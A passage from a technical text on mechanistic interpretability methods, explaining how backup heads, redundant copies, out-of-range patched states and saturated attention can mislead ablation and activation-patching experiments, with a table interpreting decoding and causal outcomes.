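When a researcher removes a head, other components may take over its work, so the removal can have a small effect even if the head was important in the intact model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that first mapped the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the heads that copy the name to the output, backup heads that normally contribute little began to copy it instead.

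Direct logit attribution can expose the compensation. If a head's contribution falls by 5 but the final logit falls by only 1, the later layers must have made up the other 4. One can measure the head's direct effect by holding the outputs of all later components at their values from the original run. Swapping a token is less likely to trigger backups than deleting a head, because later heads still receive a clear signal. The deduction model's second layer doesn't have this problem because it is the last.

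Redundant copies cause a related problem, which *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* illustrates. Its model takes six reasoning steps, each a vector, between a start marker and the answer. On a two-step calculation, the intermediate result could be decoded at all six steps, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. The paper then changed the second input, so that the model computed a wrong intermediate result, and restored one state at a time from a correct run. Restoring the start marker recovered up to 100% of the accuracy. Restoring the first reasoning step recovered about 80%, the second recovered about 70% at earlier layers, and later steps recovered 0%.

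A different intervention in the same paper suggests that the model does use the copies in the later steps. Blocking the answer position's attention to both markers and all six steps reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Leaving any one of the first four steps open restored most of the accuracy, but leaving only the start marker open did not.

The two results fit together if the start marker matters because the model computes the later steps from it. When only the third or fourth step is restored, the answer position can still read the wrong value from earlier steps. These two steps probably hold usable copies, and only the copies in the fifth and sixth look unused. If restoring a state has no effect, one should therefore restore it together with the other positions that might hold the same content, or block those positions.

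The last input of the calculation behaved differently. Probes could not find it at any of the six reasoning steps. After the paper changed this input, restoring those steps recovered nothing, while restoring the answer position in a late layer recovered everything. The model apparently sends this input directly to the answer.

### States outside the normal range

Patching can insert a vector that the model never produces. Later layers may then behave strangely, whether or not the decoded token was right. Setting a component to zero can produce such a vector if the component's usual value is far from zero, and so can multiplying a direction by a large number. Merullo and colleagues varied their components from −100 to 100 on the missing-object task, and they note that this range may not be the best one.

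Comparing the patched state's length and coordinates with those from ordinary texts reveals obvious abnormalities, but a state can look ordinary and still not fit the model's other activations. *Beyond the Training Horizon* tested this with a donor that carried the same entity as the recipient but had reached it from a different starting point. If only the entity mattered, this patch should have changed nothing. The correct next entity's probability was 0.745 without a patch, 0.344 with the matched donor and 0.038 with a donor that carried a different entity. More than half of the drop seen with the different entity therefore came from patching itself, not from the change of entity.

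This makes a matched donor a valuable control and is another reason to look for the predicted new answer. With the different entity, the counterfactual answer came first in 56% of cases, which general disruption would not explain. To remove a component, Belrose and colleagues replace its values with average values or values from another text, which keeps the component closer to its usual range.

### Attention that is already saturated

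The softmax responds weakly once one position has almost all the attention. If a position's weight is A and the other scores stay fixed, raising or lowering its score by a small amount s changes the weight by about

A (1 − A) s

At a weight of 50%, the attention weight changes at a rate of 0.25 per unit of score. At 99.2%, the average for the expected link when the deduction model completes a rule, the rate is only 0.008. The position's score would have to fall by about 4.8 before the rest of the text together received equal attention. A patch that lowers it by half that much leaves the weight above 90%, so a reader who looks only at the attention plot may conclude that the decoded token had no effect.

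If a patch changes the scores before the softmax but not the attention, the softmax is probably saturated. Plotting the difference between the two competing positions' scores solves most of this problem. One can also scale the patch δ by values from 0 to 1 and note where attention shifts from one position to the other. A random patch of equal size should be tested the same way, because two patches that both leave attention at 99% may have changed the scores by very different amounts.

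### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | Result of the test | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable and causal | The patch gives the predicted attention or output, and random patches don't | The model uses the decoded content at this point | The entity at MR-Loop's answer marker |
| Decodable only | The token is readable, but changing or moving the vector doesn't have the predicted effect | The copy is unused or in an unusable form, unless saturation, backups or other copies hid the effect | The entity in DR-Loop after five more passes |
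| Causal only | The patch has a specific effect, but no decoded token explains it | The content has no token, or the decoder reads the wrong directions | The "first or second name" direction of head 8.10 |
| Neither | No relevant token and no effect | The content is probably elsewhere, though both methods may have missed it | The last input at the six reasoning steps |
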